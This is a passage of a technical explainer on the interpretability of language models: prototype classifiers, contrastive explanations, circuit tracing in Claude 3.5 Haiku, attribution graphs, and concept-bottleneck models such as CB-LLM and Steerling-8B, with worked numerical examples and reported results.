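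With the encoder RoBERTa-large, proto-lm scored 95.8% on film reviews and 90.1% on natural language inference, compared with 95.6% and 90.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. But a version built on BART-large scored 0.9 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on inference, and one built on BioGPT scored 2.3 F1 points lower on classifying abstracts about cancer.

Accuracy generally increased up to about 1,000 prototypes, which is too many for a person to inspect. A reader sees only the few closest examples, while the logit sums over all 1,000 prototypes. Many prototypes may also have the same training text as their nearest example. Xie and colleagues found the most variety with K = 1, but larger values made the classifier slightly more accurate.

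### Similar to whom?

The explanation "this review resembles that one" is useful only if people can see the resemblance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that closeness in a network's internal space doesn't guarantee that they will. They tested an image classifier that uses prototypes and found that specially designed noise, or even JPEG compression artefacts, could distort its comparisons. A text classifier might similarly place two reviews close together because both are short or both contain "but", while the reader assumes they were matched because they share an opinion.

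Text is harder still, because nobody can turn a prototype vector directly into words. Proto-lm displays the nearest training text with the same label, but it computes with the vector itself, so the displayed text can be farther from a new review than the prototype is. If the review is 0.5 from the prototype and the displayed text is 0.6 from it in the opposite direction, the two texts are 1.1 apart. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting prototypes in text is still an open problem and that their explanations depend on an encoder that is not interpretable.

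Human studies give some evidence that the resemblances are meaningful. In a large crowdsourced study, ProSeNet's sentiment prototypes matched human judgement well. Xie and colleagues asked three workers to predict proto-lm's decisions on 50 examples from each of two tasks. When shown the five closest prototypes, the workers correctly predicted 90% of decisions about film-review sentences and 92% of decisions about whether a sentence answered a question. They predicted 42% and 49% with random prototypes, and 87% and 90% with word scores from LIME.

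The advantage over LIME is small. The comparison with random prototypes doesn't settle the question, because a worker who sees five enthusiastic reviews will guess "positive" whatever feature made the model treat them as similar. A better test would change the feature that people think two texts share and measure whether the distance between them grows. Das and colleagues' pilot study found that prototypes improved people's own labelling only when the model was accurate enough.

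ProtoLens, the model in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024), matches each prototype with a particular span of the input, so the reader knows which part to compare. During training, it also aligns the prototypes with representative texts from the data, which makes the displayed example a better stand-in for the prototype's vector. How close a span is to a prototype still depends on the encoder.

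### Why classification suits these designs

Concept bottlenecks and prototypes benefit from having only a few labels. ChatGPT can list concepts for two kinds of review or 14 encyclopedia categories, and designers can reserve prototypes for each label. The final layer also stays small. CB-LLM's Yelp classifier connects 248 concepts to two labels with at most 496 weights, many of them zero. Connecting the same concepts to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take 12.4 million weights.

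A classifier also makes only one decision per text, so a person can check one list of scores and correct a mistake before anything depends on it. In tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, the useful concepts describe the whole passage. People can read a review and agree on whether the service was good, so designers can train on that concept and raters can check it. Knowing that the service was good doesn't determine whether the next word should be "the" or "our", so for text generation Sun and colleagues had to add a channel of unnamed neurons alongside the concepts.

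## Why is it harder to explain a model that writes one token at a time?

A design that works for classifiers is harder to apply to a language model because it has to explain hundreds of choices in a row, each among perhaps 100,000 tokens instead of a few labels.

### Too many numbers

The prototype classifier proto-lm connects 1,000 prototypes to two labels with a table of 2,000 weights. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers the same design for a language model, with every token in the vocabulary as a label, and rejects it because the table would be "prohibitively large". With the 100,281-token vocabulary of Steerling-8B, 4,096 prototypes would need about 411 million weights. The 16,384 prototypes in the paper's largest model would need 1.64 billion, roughly as many as the whole model has without the table. The model would also have to use the entire table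 for every token it wrote. Instead, the paper's prototypes reconstruct the hidden state, which then passes through the model's ordinary output layer.

More computing power would help with the weights, but it wouldn't reduce the number of scores a person has to read. Steerling-8B scores each token on about 33,000 named concepts, so a 500-token answer produces some 16.5 million scores. Reading one score per second without stopping, a person would need more than six months to get through them. The finished model keeps only the 16 strongest named concepts for each token. That still leaves 8,000 scores, which would take over two hours to read at the same rate, while the answer itself takes two minutes.

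### Word fragments and passage-long ideas

A concept such as "good service" describes a sentence or a paragraph, whereas a token may be smaller than a word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that raised the logits of the tokens "ra" and "bit" but lowered the logit of "rabbit", even though all three can be used to write the same word. After "ra", the main reason for "bit" is that it completes the word, and no concept about animals describes that reason well.

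Training labels have the opposite problem of being too coarse. Madsen and colleagues split their training texts into passages of roughly 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code) and had a smaller model label each passage as a whole. One passage describes a fishing trip in a Pokémon cartoon, and its tags include "fishing-techniques" and a "casual" tone. The word "hooked" probably has something to do with fishing, but no label records this, and no single word makes the passage casual. A concept layer trained on such labels has to learn where in the passage each concept belongs. The result is also hard to check, because people have no obvious way to decide how much a word like "the" contributes to a review's praise for the service.

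A designer could instead train the model to predict larger units. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) describes training methods that treat different wordings of the same idea as one target, but notes that they leave the architecture as opaque as before. Larger units also may not match human concepts, since some models merge tokens only to save computation. Shani also points out that a model with explicit concepts may not combine them by general rules. For example, it could have readable units for "not" and "good" and still handle "not good" as a memorised phrase.

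### Why this word and not another?

Suppose a language model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The usual post-hoc methods tend to attribute this choice to the preceding word, "from". That is partly right, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", which rules out most of the vocabulary. But it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

The example comes from Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They argue that each choice of token settles several things at once, such as part of speech, tense, number and meaning, and that a single explanation lumps together the evidence for all of them. A contrastive explanation asks instead why the model chose one token, the target, rather than another, the foil. One version deletes each input word in turn:

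contrastive score = (fall in the target's logit) − (fall in the foil's logit)

The table shows how this works, with invented numbers.

| Deleted word | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Fall for "walking" | "Barking", not "crying" | "Barking", not "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| dog | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| from | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

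For "barking" alone, "from" matters most, but it has little effect in either contrast because it supports all three verbs. "Dog" is then the reason for not choosing "crying", and "stop" is the reason for not choosing "walking", since people rarely ask anyone to stop a dog from walking. Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2. They also adapted two gradient methods, which need less computation because they don't rerun the model for every word.

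The researchers tested these explanations on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". They applied each method to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model, and checked whether it ranked the deciding word highly. Contrastive explanations did better overall, and ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive explanations grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one.

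The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two easily confused words GPT-2 had preferred. In half the examples, GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
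| Deletion, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Deletion, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding contrast to the explanations raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 points, which Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. But random guessing would give 50%, so the students could still hardly predict GPT-2's mistakes, where they would most need an explanation. For the deletion method, usefulness ratings rose by 18 points, so much of the improvement may have been in how convincing the explanations looked.

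Contrastive explanations are easy to add to a model whose logits are sums of named contributions. Subtracting each concept's contribution to "crying" from its contribution to "barking" gives a difference for each concept, and anything that supports both words equally cancels out. Choosing the foil, the word to compare the target against, is harder because a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens offers 100,280 foils. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 common foils by the input words that set them apart from the target. For the target "black", one group consisted mostly of other colours and another of words such as "Asian", "British" and "European". A few contrasts might therefore represent most of the vocabulary, although someone still has to decide which of them matters.

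### No state for a missing word

Deletion tests on classifiers became more trustworthy once researchers fine-tuned the classifiers on texts with missing words. Ordinary language models are not trained on such gaps, because in left-to-right training every earlier position holds a real token. Yin and Neubig replaced each deleted word's vector with zeros, but Madsen and colleagues object that training never teaches these models to treat a vector of zeros, or a padding token, as an absence of information.

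Madsen and colleagues therefore trained Steerling-8B to fill in tokens hidden at random instead of predicting the next token, so its mask token comes to mean that nothing is known about a position.

With an ordinary language model, a researcher can instead replace "dog" with another word. "Can you stop the baby from" is normal English, and the model can process it easily. But this measures the effect of "dog" compared with "baby", and a comparison with "cat" would give a different number. The explanation then depends on a contrast in the input as well as in the output.

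### The last step and the steps before it

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.

A model with a readable last layer might split a logit of 5.5 for "Austin" into +3.0 for "state capitals", +2.0 for "cities in Texas" and +0.5 for everything else. Even if the sum were exact, the list would look the same whether the model had first worked out the state or had memorised that questions about Dallas and a capital end in "Austin". A memorised answer about Dallas wouldn't help the model with a question about a small Texan town. The list explains only how the concepts produced the token, and not the reasoning in the earlier layers that produced the concepts.

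To look at those layers, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute that approximates the original model. It replaces the feed-forward blocks with a more interpretable component, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. For Haiku, this component had 30 million features, many of which a person could name from the texts that activate them. They traced which features had led to "Austin" and grouped related ones by hand. They found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped "Texas".

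Since the substitute might work differently from Haiku, they tested the path by changing features in Haiku itself:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that prepare the model to name a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing "capital" had the reverse effect, weakening the preparation to name a capital while leaving "Texas" largely unchanged.
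- Suppressing the preparation to name a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.
- Replacing "Texas" with "California" features, taken from the same question about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The replacement test is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". It shows that the middle step can determine the answer, but not how much that step contributed in the normal run, when the shortcut was also active. Some of the interventions were rather unnatural. Suppression set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, and training may not have prepared the model for that state. Some replacements with places other than US states worked only with a stronger intervention. But the finding does not seem peculiar to Haiku, because *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found a very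 similar two-step circuit in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

In the same way, a readable last layer might not show the cause of an error. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes fail two-step questions because they work out the intermediate answer too late for the remaining layers to carry out the second step. The last layer would show which concepts favoured the wrong city, but not that the model had worked out "Texas" too late.

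A classifier's backbone also hides intermediate steps, but the reasons for a restaurant rating are usually in the review, where a reader can check them. The intermediate step "Texas", however, appears in neither the question nor the answer. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes at the output layer expose only the end of the computation. They suggest also placing prototypes inside the transformer layers, so that a user could see which earlier prototypes activated the final ones.

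### A graph that grows with the answer

Each token in a longer answer depends on both the prompt and the tokens the model has already written, but many explanation methods leave out the influence of those earlier tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes the usual practice, which is to score the prompt's direct influence on each generated token, add up the scores and discard the influence of one generated token on another.

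Suppose the prompt says that a crate holds 12 eggs, a shop has 5 crates, and the shop sells 10 eggs. The model writes "5 crates hold 60 eggs" and then "So 50 are left". In this invented example, the intermediate sentence depends equally on the first two facts, and the final sentence depends mostly on the intermediate one.

| Source | Direct influence on the final sentence | Total influence of the prompt |
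|---|---|---|
| A crate holds 12 eggs | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| The shop has 5 crates | 0 | 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| It sells 10 eggs | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| "5 crates hold 60 eggs" (written by the model) | 0.7 | passed back to the prompt |

An explanation based only on direct influence would leave out the number of crates, without which nobody could solve the problem. CAGE, the method that Walker and Ewetz propose, keeps all the influences in a graph and follows them back to the prompt. If the matrix A holds the direct influences, the total is

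A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths with one intermediate stop, A³ paths with two, and so on. The sum ends by itself because influence only runs forward in the text. On tasks that required several steps of reasoning, with Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE made explanations more faithful by up to 40% on average, and by up to 134% in the best case.

The graph gets large quickly. With P tokens in the prompt and Y in the answer, it has

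P × Y + Y(Y − 1)/2

possible connections. A 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer give 174,750, and doubling the length of the answer more than triples the number. Walker and Ewetz reduce the cost by working with whole sentences, and they can also remove weak connections to make the graph readable.

They present the graph as a simplification, not as a record of the model's internal computation. It assumes that influence multiplies along each path, and it sets negative influences to zero, so it doesn't show when a sentence made the answer less likely. It also shows how strongly one piece of text affected another, but not what happened in between. The Dallas question has a one-token answer, so its graph would only connect the words of the prompt directly to the answer and would not show the intermediate step, Texas.

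A language model sometimes chooses a word to lead up to another that it has not yet written. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A graph of tokens might show that the line break influenced the words after it, but not that the model had planned a rhyme there. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan ahead or their method missed some of the plans.

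Random sampling complicates the graph further. In the earlier film example, "fine" had a probability of 0.24 and "superb" 0.67. If the model sampled "fine", an explanation of the logits would show why the word had that probability but not why it was drawn. Every later token would still depend on that word.

### Complete, or short enough to read?

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a faithful description of even a simple response seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Even after they remove the less important parts, a trained reader needs one to two hours to get the overall picture for a single output token. At one hour per token, a 500-token answer would take about three months of full-time work. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they estimate that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms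 involved.

Automation can save some of this work. *ADAG* groups the features and describes each group without human help. But it used 64 groups for a set of questions about capitals, and somebody still has to read the descriptions.

Ley and colleagues measured the conflict between completeness and brevity, at least for the last layer. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and limited how many prototypes could be active for each token. A residual channel carried the rest of the hidden state. The next table shows the prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The last column is an average that gives more weight to the prototypes that contributed most.

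| Active prototypes per token | Loss | Increase without the residual channel | Rank of the predicted token among those each prototype favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.253 | 0.951 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.251 | 0.636 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 1.250 | 0.364 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 1.246 | 0.196 | 43.1 |

All four models predicted about equally well. With eight prototypes, the explanation was short and specific. For a sentence about a dragon, the most important prototype favoured "dragon", "knight" and "king", whereas with 16 it favoured "story", "bird" and "and". But the shorter list also left out more. Removing the residual channel from the eight-prototype model increased the loss by 0.951, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.6. With 64 prototypes, it fell by a factor of only 1.2. Some of the increase in loss may occur because the models were not trained without the channel,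 but that would not obviously explain why the increase shrinks so steadily as the number of prototypes grows.

A reader can make the explanation much shorter by asking about only a few tokens. If a long answer names Houston as the capital of Texas, the reader can ask why the model wrote "Houston" instead of "Austin", and a short explanation may be enough. This works when the reader already knows which token to doubt. Someone checking a model for hidden problems usually doesn't, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters. They would therefore treat a search that found nothing as only weak evidence that a model is safe.

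## Can a language model choose each token through named concepts?

A concept bottleneck reduces a classifier's decision to a short sum of scores for named concepts. A language model built the same way would give such a sum for every token it writes. CB-LLM and Steerling-8B both attempt this, but both need a second path for information that the named concepts don't capture. The more a model relies on this second path, the less its named concepts explain its choice of token.

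### Concept neurons and a second path

To build the text-generating version of CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues start from Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, and change the step between its final hidden state and the logits. The hidden state now passes through two layers side by side. One contains concept neurons, each with a name such as "sports news", and the other contains neurons without names. An output layer adds up both:

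logit of token y = w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + v₁u₁ + … + vₘuₘ

Here c₁ to cₖ are the activations of the concept neurons, u₁ to uₘ are those of the unnamed neurons, and the w's and v's are their weights for token y.

The concepts in the experiments are the labels of four datasets, so there are between 2 and 14 of them. With so few concepts, the output layer could easily get nearly all of a token's score from the unnamed neurons. If those neurons added 5.0 to the score for "goalkeeper" and the concept "sports news" added 0.1, the total would be correct, but switching off "sports news" would hardly change the text.

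Sun and colleagues try to prevent this with adversarial training. A small linear classifier tries to guess the concept from the unnamed neurons, while the unnamed layer learns to make the guesses uninformative, which for four news topics means 25% each. All parts train together on the sum of five terms:

- the error in the concept scores
- the error in predicting the next token
- the error of the small classifier
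- a term that is lowest when the classifier's guesses are uniform
- a penalty that pushes many of the weights from concepts to tokens towards zero

After training, they discard the small classifier.

Steering was tested by setting one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, having the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and using a separate classifier to check whether the text fitted the concept. Fluency was measured by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a second language model. A perplexity of 13 means that the second model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 13 equally likely tokens.

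| | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concept detected in a text | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Steering succeeds | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering succeeds, no adversary | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, no adversary | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

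Detection was within a point of a Llama model fine-tuned only to classify. The adversary clearly increased the influence of the concept neurons, especially for the 14 encyclopedia categories. Perplexity doubled on Yelp reviews, and adding the adversary raised it on all four datasets. Sun and colleagues still consider the fluency similar to that of ordinary Llama, because garbled text can reach a perplexity of about 500. Making the model rely on concept neurons probably conflicts with keeping it fluent. A neuron that helps to produce "goalkeeper" also indicates that the text is about sport, so removing the topic from the unnamed layer also removes some information about words.

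The design is useful when somebody wants to control only a few concepts. Sun and colleagues trained a chatbot with four concept neurons, two for detecting harmless and harmful requests and two for producing benign and toxic replies. It detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy, and 91% of attempts to steer its replies succeeded. But forcing a neuron to 100 shows what effect the concept can have, not how much it contributes to an ordinary token. A user of the news model might learn that a text is about business, but not why the model chose "shares" instead of "profits" as the next word.

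### A library of 33,732 concepts

Explaining individual words takes far more concepts, which can come from the model or from people. Shani lists CoCoMix (Tack et al., 2025) among approaches that train a model on continuous concept representations as well as tokens. These representations come from inside a model, so nobody has fixed their meanings beforehand.

Guide Labs did the opposite with Steerling-8B and fixed the names before training. Madsen and colleagues built the list with a pipeline called Atlas, which works in three stages:

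1. **Tagging.** A language model with 24 billion parameters writes 10 to 15 tags for each of 44 million passages. This gives about 14 million different tags.
2. **Grouping.** An algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. The pipeline drops about 17,000 incoherent groups, has the language model name the rest, and merges near-duplicates.
3. **Labelling.** A much smaller model learns to assign the concepts and labels all 11 billion passages in the training data.

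The finished library has 33,732 entries, mostly topics, with about 80 for tone. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, which reflects the texts they came from.

The labels are rough. The 24-billion-parameter model that generated the original tags also rated how strongly each assigned concept was present in held-out passages, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The average was 2.94, or roughly "moderately present". Using the same model for both tasks may have inflated the ratings, although people who rated matched samples at the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

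#### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept, they collected the words that are unusually common in passages with that label:

lift = (frequency of the word in passages with the concept) / (frequency of the word overall)

If "goalkeeper" is one word in 1,000 in passages about football but one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

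In the first part of the study, nine people looked at such word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They suggested their own names and rated how clearly the words formed one concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of cases, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. Names of different concepts with similar meanings averaged 2.72, and names from nearby branches of a library classification averaged 2.08.

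So the names describe groups of texts well, at least where the groups make sense. But the word lists came from labelled texts, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show that the model's internal quantity for "football" represents football. To test this, Madsen and colleagues looked at which tokens each concept favours in the output layer and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. This result is more informative because no part of the main pretraining objective directly rewards the match.

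### One logit, worked through

Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the backbone and the output layer. It splits each hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the 33,732 *known* concepts. Each has a vector, learned in training, and an activation between 0 and 1 for each token. The module multiplies every vector by its activation and adds up the results. The second part, û, works the same way for 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which the model learns without labels. The third part, ε, is the residual, defined as whatever remains:

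ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer computes a token's logit by multiplying each number in h by a weight and adding up the products. It can do this separately for each of the three parts of h, so the logit is the sum of three contributions, one from each part.

Suppose the model has to fill the blank in "The plot drags but the acting is ___", and its hidden states have two numbers instead of the real 4,096. The hidden state is (2.1, 1.3) and the output weights for "superb" are (2, 1), so the logit is 2 × 2.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 5.5. With invented concepts, it might split like this:

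| Part | Activation | Vector | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for acting (known) | 0.9 | (1.5, 0) | (1.35, 0) | +2.7 |
| Film reviews (known) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) | +1.0 |
| An unknown concept | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | +1.2 |
| Residual | | | (0.1, 0.4) | +0.6 |
| Total | | | (2.1, 1.3) | +5.5 |

Setting "praise for acting" to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit to 2.8, exactly as expected from the table. To explain a longer stretch of text, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions across all the tokens in it. From mid-training (a second, shorter round of training) onwards, the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token.

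### Learning from labels for whole passages

Because the labels don't show which word expresses a concept, Madsen and colleagues combine the activations of individual tokens into one probability for the passage:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

where k₁ to kₙ are the concept's activations at the n tokens that the model has to predict. This is a soft version of the logical OR, because one high activation is enough. With activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the passage gets a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.84.

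The rule lets the model place the concept anywhere in the passage, including on tokens where it doesn't belong. An activation of 0.02 at each of 150 tokens gives a probability of 0.95, the same as a single token at 0.95. The model could therefore match a concept's label by activating the concept weakly at every token.

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

- **Language modelling loss:** the error in predicting tokens, computed after the hidden state has gone through the concept module.
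- **Concept loss:** the mismatch between the passage probabilities and the labels.
- **Reconstruction loss:** the squared distance between û and what remains of h after subtracting the concepts in the labels. This pushes the unknown concepts to cover what the known ones miss, which keeps the residual small.
- **Independence loss:** a penalty on linear correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

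Two further measures encourage the model to use its concepts. Training randomly sets parts of the residual to zero, so that the model can't depend on it. Early in training, the module uses the labelled concepts instead of its own predictions, and in pretraining it continues to do so at least half the time. This limits leakage, which the language modelling loss would otherwise encourage. In a trial with a smaller model, the match between concepts and their favoured tokens scored about 2.6 out of 5 when the labelled concepts were phased out completely, and 3.7 when they stayed in use half the time.

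### Why Steerling-8B fills in blanks

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, and it generates text the same way. It starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats this until the block is complete. Each position can use information from anywhere in its own block and from earlier blocks, but not from later ones.

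Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly for its meaningful mask token, and they give two other reasons. Concepts often span several words, so it helps to predict the words of a phrase together. And if somebody steers the model towards a concept, the model can express it wherever it fits in the block, not necessarily in the next word.

An ordinary diffusion model is slow because any change can affect every position, so it has to recompute the whole text at each step. Steerling-8B can store its results for finished blocks and reuse them. An earlier block-based method could do this too, but it had to process two copies of each text during training, which roughly doubled the computation.

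Named concepts don't require diffusion. Madsen and colleagues added the same concept module to left-to-right models, and it worked in much the same way. The diffusion design mainly helps explain the influence of input words. To measure this influence, they gradually change an input word's vector from the mask to the actual word and add up the gradients along the way. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, because each position in the training data contains either a mask or a word and never a mixture, although Madsen and colleagues describe all the points on the path as states the model was trained on.

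Steerling-8B also comes with a search for similar training passages. A separate network translates the model's hidden states into the format of an index that another model built. The search therefore doesn't use the model's own computation, and Madsen and colleagues say that it finds resemblance, not influence.

### What do the concepts cost?

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account from Guide Labs, described interpretability as a "fixed tax", meaning a small loss of performance that doesn't grow with the model. The later report tests this claim with left-to-right and diffusion models of up to 5 billion parameters, each with and without the concept module.

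The results broadly support the claim, but less precisely than its wording suggests. As compute increased, prediction loss fell slightly faster in models with concepts than in those without. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the disadvantage small models face in having to support the same library as large ones. The module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. When the researchers extrapolated the fitted curves to unlimited compute, the predicted final loss was even lower with concepts than without (1.19 and 1.86 for left-to-right models), but that seems unlikely, and the uncertainty was large. The abstract also gives the range of compute as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets listed for these runs differ by a factor of about 50.

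Madsen and colleagues' most convincing result is their prediction of Steerling-8B's loss from the small diffusion models alone. They predicted 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, even though Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. All four of their interpretability measures, including the match between concepts and tokens, also improved with compute.

The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The training compute figures are relative to Steerling-8B and come from the company's summary of the report. The scores are average percentages on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six after it.

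| Model | Training compute | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of the other models, none of which is recent. This gap is the basis for the report's claim that Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10% of them. After instruction tuning, the gap is about 12 points. LLaDA, the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, leads by 10 points before tuning and 21 after.

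The gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone, because the models also differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues found two other causes in their pretraining. The data contained little mathematics and code, and masking up to 80% of the tokens towards the end of the run lowered scores on tests of knowledge. Mid-training on another 150 billion tokens largely repaired this, raising accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. A comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model that had the same training but no concept module would show most clearly how much the concepts lower performance at this size.

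### Steering fails, then partly works

If concepts control the output, strengthening one should change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts by adding each concept's vector to the hidden states in the upper layers of the backbone. A language model then gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. They combined the scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

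| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering the pretrained model made the concept more visible than prompting did, but it also made the text worse. For about a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered. They explain that the model was never trained with such steering, so it had not learned to respond to it.

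This is consistent with the exact sum in the worked example. Changing an activation in the last step has a predictable effect on the logit, but steering acts earlier, and its effect depends on layers that the sum doesn't describe.

During mid-training, the researchers therefore taught the model to respond to steering. They used a smaller dataset with labels for individual tokens, added concept vectors at the labelled positions, and rewarded the model for activating the concept and favouring words typical of it. Steering improved, but its overall score was still no better than prompting had achieved with the pretrained model. A shorter experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from the rest of mid-training rather than the steering practice. The concept score was 1.21 without the practice and 1.24 with it. The practice improved quality more, from 0.99 to 1.14.

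Removing a concept also had a side effect: it raised the logits of tokens that the concept had lowered. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", the model began to favour unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract only the concept's positive contributions, which avoids this but means that suppression no longer simply reverses the concept's effect.

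### An exact sum that any concepts would satisfy

The residual guarantees that the parts add up, whatever the concepts are. Suppose the model made a bizarre mistake and replaced "praise for acting" with "tax law", also at an activation of 0.9 but with the vector (1, 1). The table would become:

| Part | Share of the hidden state | Contribution to "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law (known) | (0.9, 0.9) | +2.7 |
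| Film reviews (known) | (0.25, 0.5) | +1.0 |
| An unknown concept | (0.4, 0.4) | +1.2 |
| Residual | (0.55, −0.5) | +0.6 |
| Total | (2.1, 1.3) | +5.5 |

The explanation is absurd, but the logit is the same and the sum is still exact because the residual changes to make up the difference. This would also work for an ordinary language model with any list of vectors, so an exact sum is not evidence that the model uses the named concepts.

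Madsen and colleagues note that with the residual, the state passed to the output layer is identical to h. The concept module therefore changes what the output layer receives only when someone intervenes. Interventions have their predicted effect only because the person making them holds the residual fixed. If the model recomputed the residual after someone set "praise for acting" to zero, the residual would absorb the change and the logit would stay at 5.5.

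The concept heads, the small networks that compute the activations, therefore resemble the probe on the film-review classifier, whose output the classifier never used. An important difference is that the heads train together with the backbone. The concept loss shapes the hidden states, and randomly removing parts of the residual encourages the model to put useful information into the concepts. Only experiments can show how well this works, because it doesn't follow from the sum.

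Ismail and colleagues' earlier design passed only k̂ + û to the output layer, without a residual, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. When Madsen and colleagues tried this on a smaller model, its prediction loss was clearly higher throughout training, and its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short texts fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because they judged the drop in capability too large.

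#### How much of a prediction do the concepts explain?

To measure how much the model relies on the residual, Madsen and colleagues compute a *concept contribution* from the absolute sizes of the three parts:

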